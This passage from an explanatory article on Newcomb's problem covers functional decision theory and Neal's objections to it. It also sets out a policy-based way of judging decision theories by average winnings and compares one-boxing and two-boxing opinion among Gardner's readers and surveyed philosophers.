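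### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing, but not because one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full. An agent choosing the best output for her decision procedure must consider that the same procedure may be running elsewhere. In the passage Neal quotes, the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behaviour. When she imagines her procedure recommending both boxes, she must also imagine the model doing the same, and the predictor therefore leaving the opaque box empty.

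The theory gives a different answer in the ordinary smoking case, where Susan should smoke because changing what her procedure recommends would not remove a lesion. This matches most people's judgement, and the theory still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Neal points out that a predictor that relies on church membership lists or bowling scores has no model of anyone's reasoning. The participant's bowling scores would be the same even if her decision procedure had recommended something else. Functional decision theory may therefore recommend taking both boxes against such a predictor. Its followers would then leave with about $1,000 most of the time, and one-boxers could object that the theory makes them poorer. This would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the theory works where CDT and EDT fail.

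They could reply that the predictor's statistics came from earlier participants, some of whom used the same procedure. If the procedure had recommended one box, those people would have one-boxed, and the predictor might now expect the same of her. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". How much it would change the prediction depends on how many people in her category reason as she does. The standard conditions don't specify this, because they require a certain accuracy but no particular method of prediction. EDT and CDT can usually be applied without that information, but functional decision theory can't.

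Functional decision theory applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the participant. But if the simulation is conscious, she can't tell whether she is the simulation, so CDT also recommends one box. Neal wonders whether any model could be too detailed to count as mere statistics but not detailed enough to be conscious. Many models would fit that description for a participant who rejects functionalism and is therefore sure that she isn't a simulation. CDT would recommend that she take both boxes, and functional decision theory would recommend one.

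### Judging a theory instead of an act

Philosophers often say that one theory does better than another in Newcomb's problem without saying how they measure success. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, published in June 2026, criticizes this and proposes judging each theory by how well off people would be on average if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it, perhaps through education.

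Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let a be the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and b the chance that it does so if everyone follows EDT. With an accurate enough predictor, followers of CDT take both boxes and followers of EDT take one, so the average winnings are

CDT: x + (1 − a) × z

EDT: (1 − b) × z

CDT does better when a − b is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the standard prizes. The comparison therefore depends on how much the theory people follow affects the forecast. If the predictor uses only facts such as age and sex, which learning decision theory can't change, a and b are equal and CDT leaves everyone $1,000 better off. But the theory might show in people's eye movements, body language or brain activity. If these signs shift the predictor's forecasts by more than a tenth of a percentage point, EDT does better.

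This makes precise the idea that it pays to be a one-boxer, but it doesn't settle what a participant should do in front of the boxes. The policy takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast, when how people think can still influence the forecast. Under CDT, the policy-maker should also teach EDT if this raised the chance of a full box enough, just as a participant should bind herself before the examination. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, each graduate should still take both under CDT.

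Making everyone follow the same theory also removes one of the groups that the standard setup requires. The proposed measure therefore applies to education and policy, but Newcomb's problem is about what one person should do when other people choose differently.

### How opinion divides

Of the first readers who wrote to Gardner's column, 89 were one-boxers and 37 were two-boxers. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that the predictor couldn't exist, and five recommended some form of cheating. One reader who wanted a "creative" way out suggested that, before choosing, he offer to sell somebody else the contents of his choice for $10,000.

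Many of the one-boxers said that anyone convinced by the dominance argument would take both boxes and get only $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen the choice. They saw the argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple, because people who accept the dominance argument expect to get only $1,000 and still think they should take both boxes. The two-boxers made almost no attempt to explain where the one-boxers had gone wrong.

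In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent favoured two boxes and 31.2 percent favoured one. Among those who favoured either option, 44 percent were one-boxers, compared with 71 percent of Gardner's correspondents.

Neither group is a random sample. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle may be unusual, and philosophers who answer a survey may have learned the problem from a teacher with firm views. The survey question also named the problem without specifying the predictor's accuracy or method, so some respondents may have pictured a predictor that is right nine times in ten, and others one that never fails.
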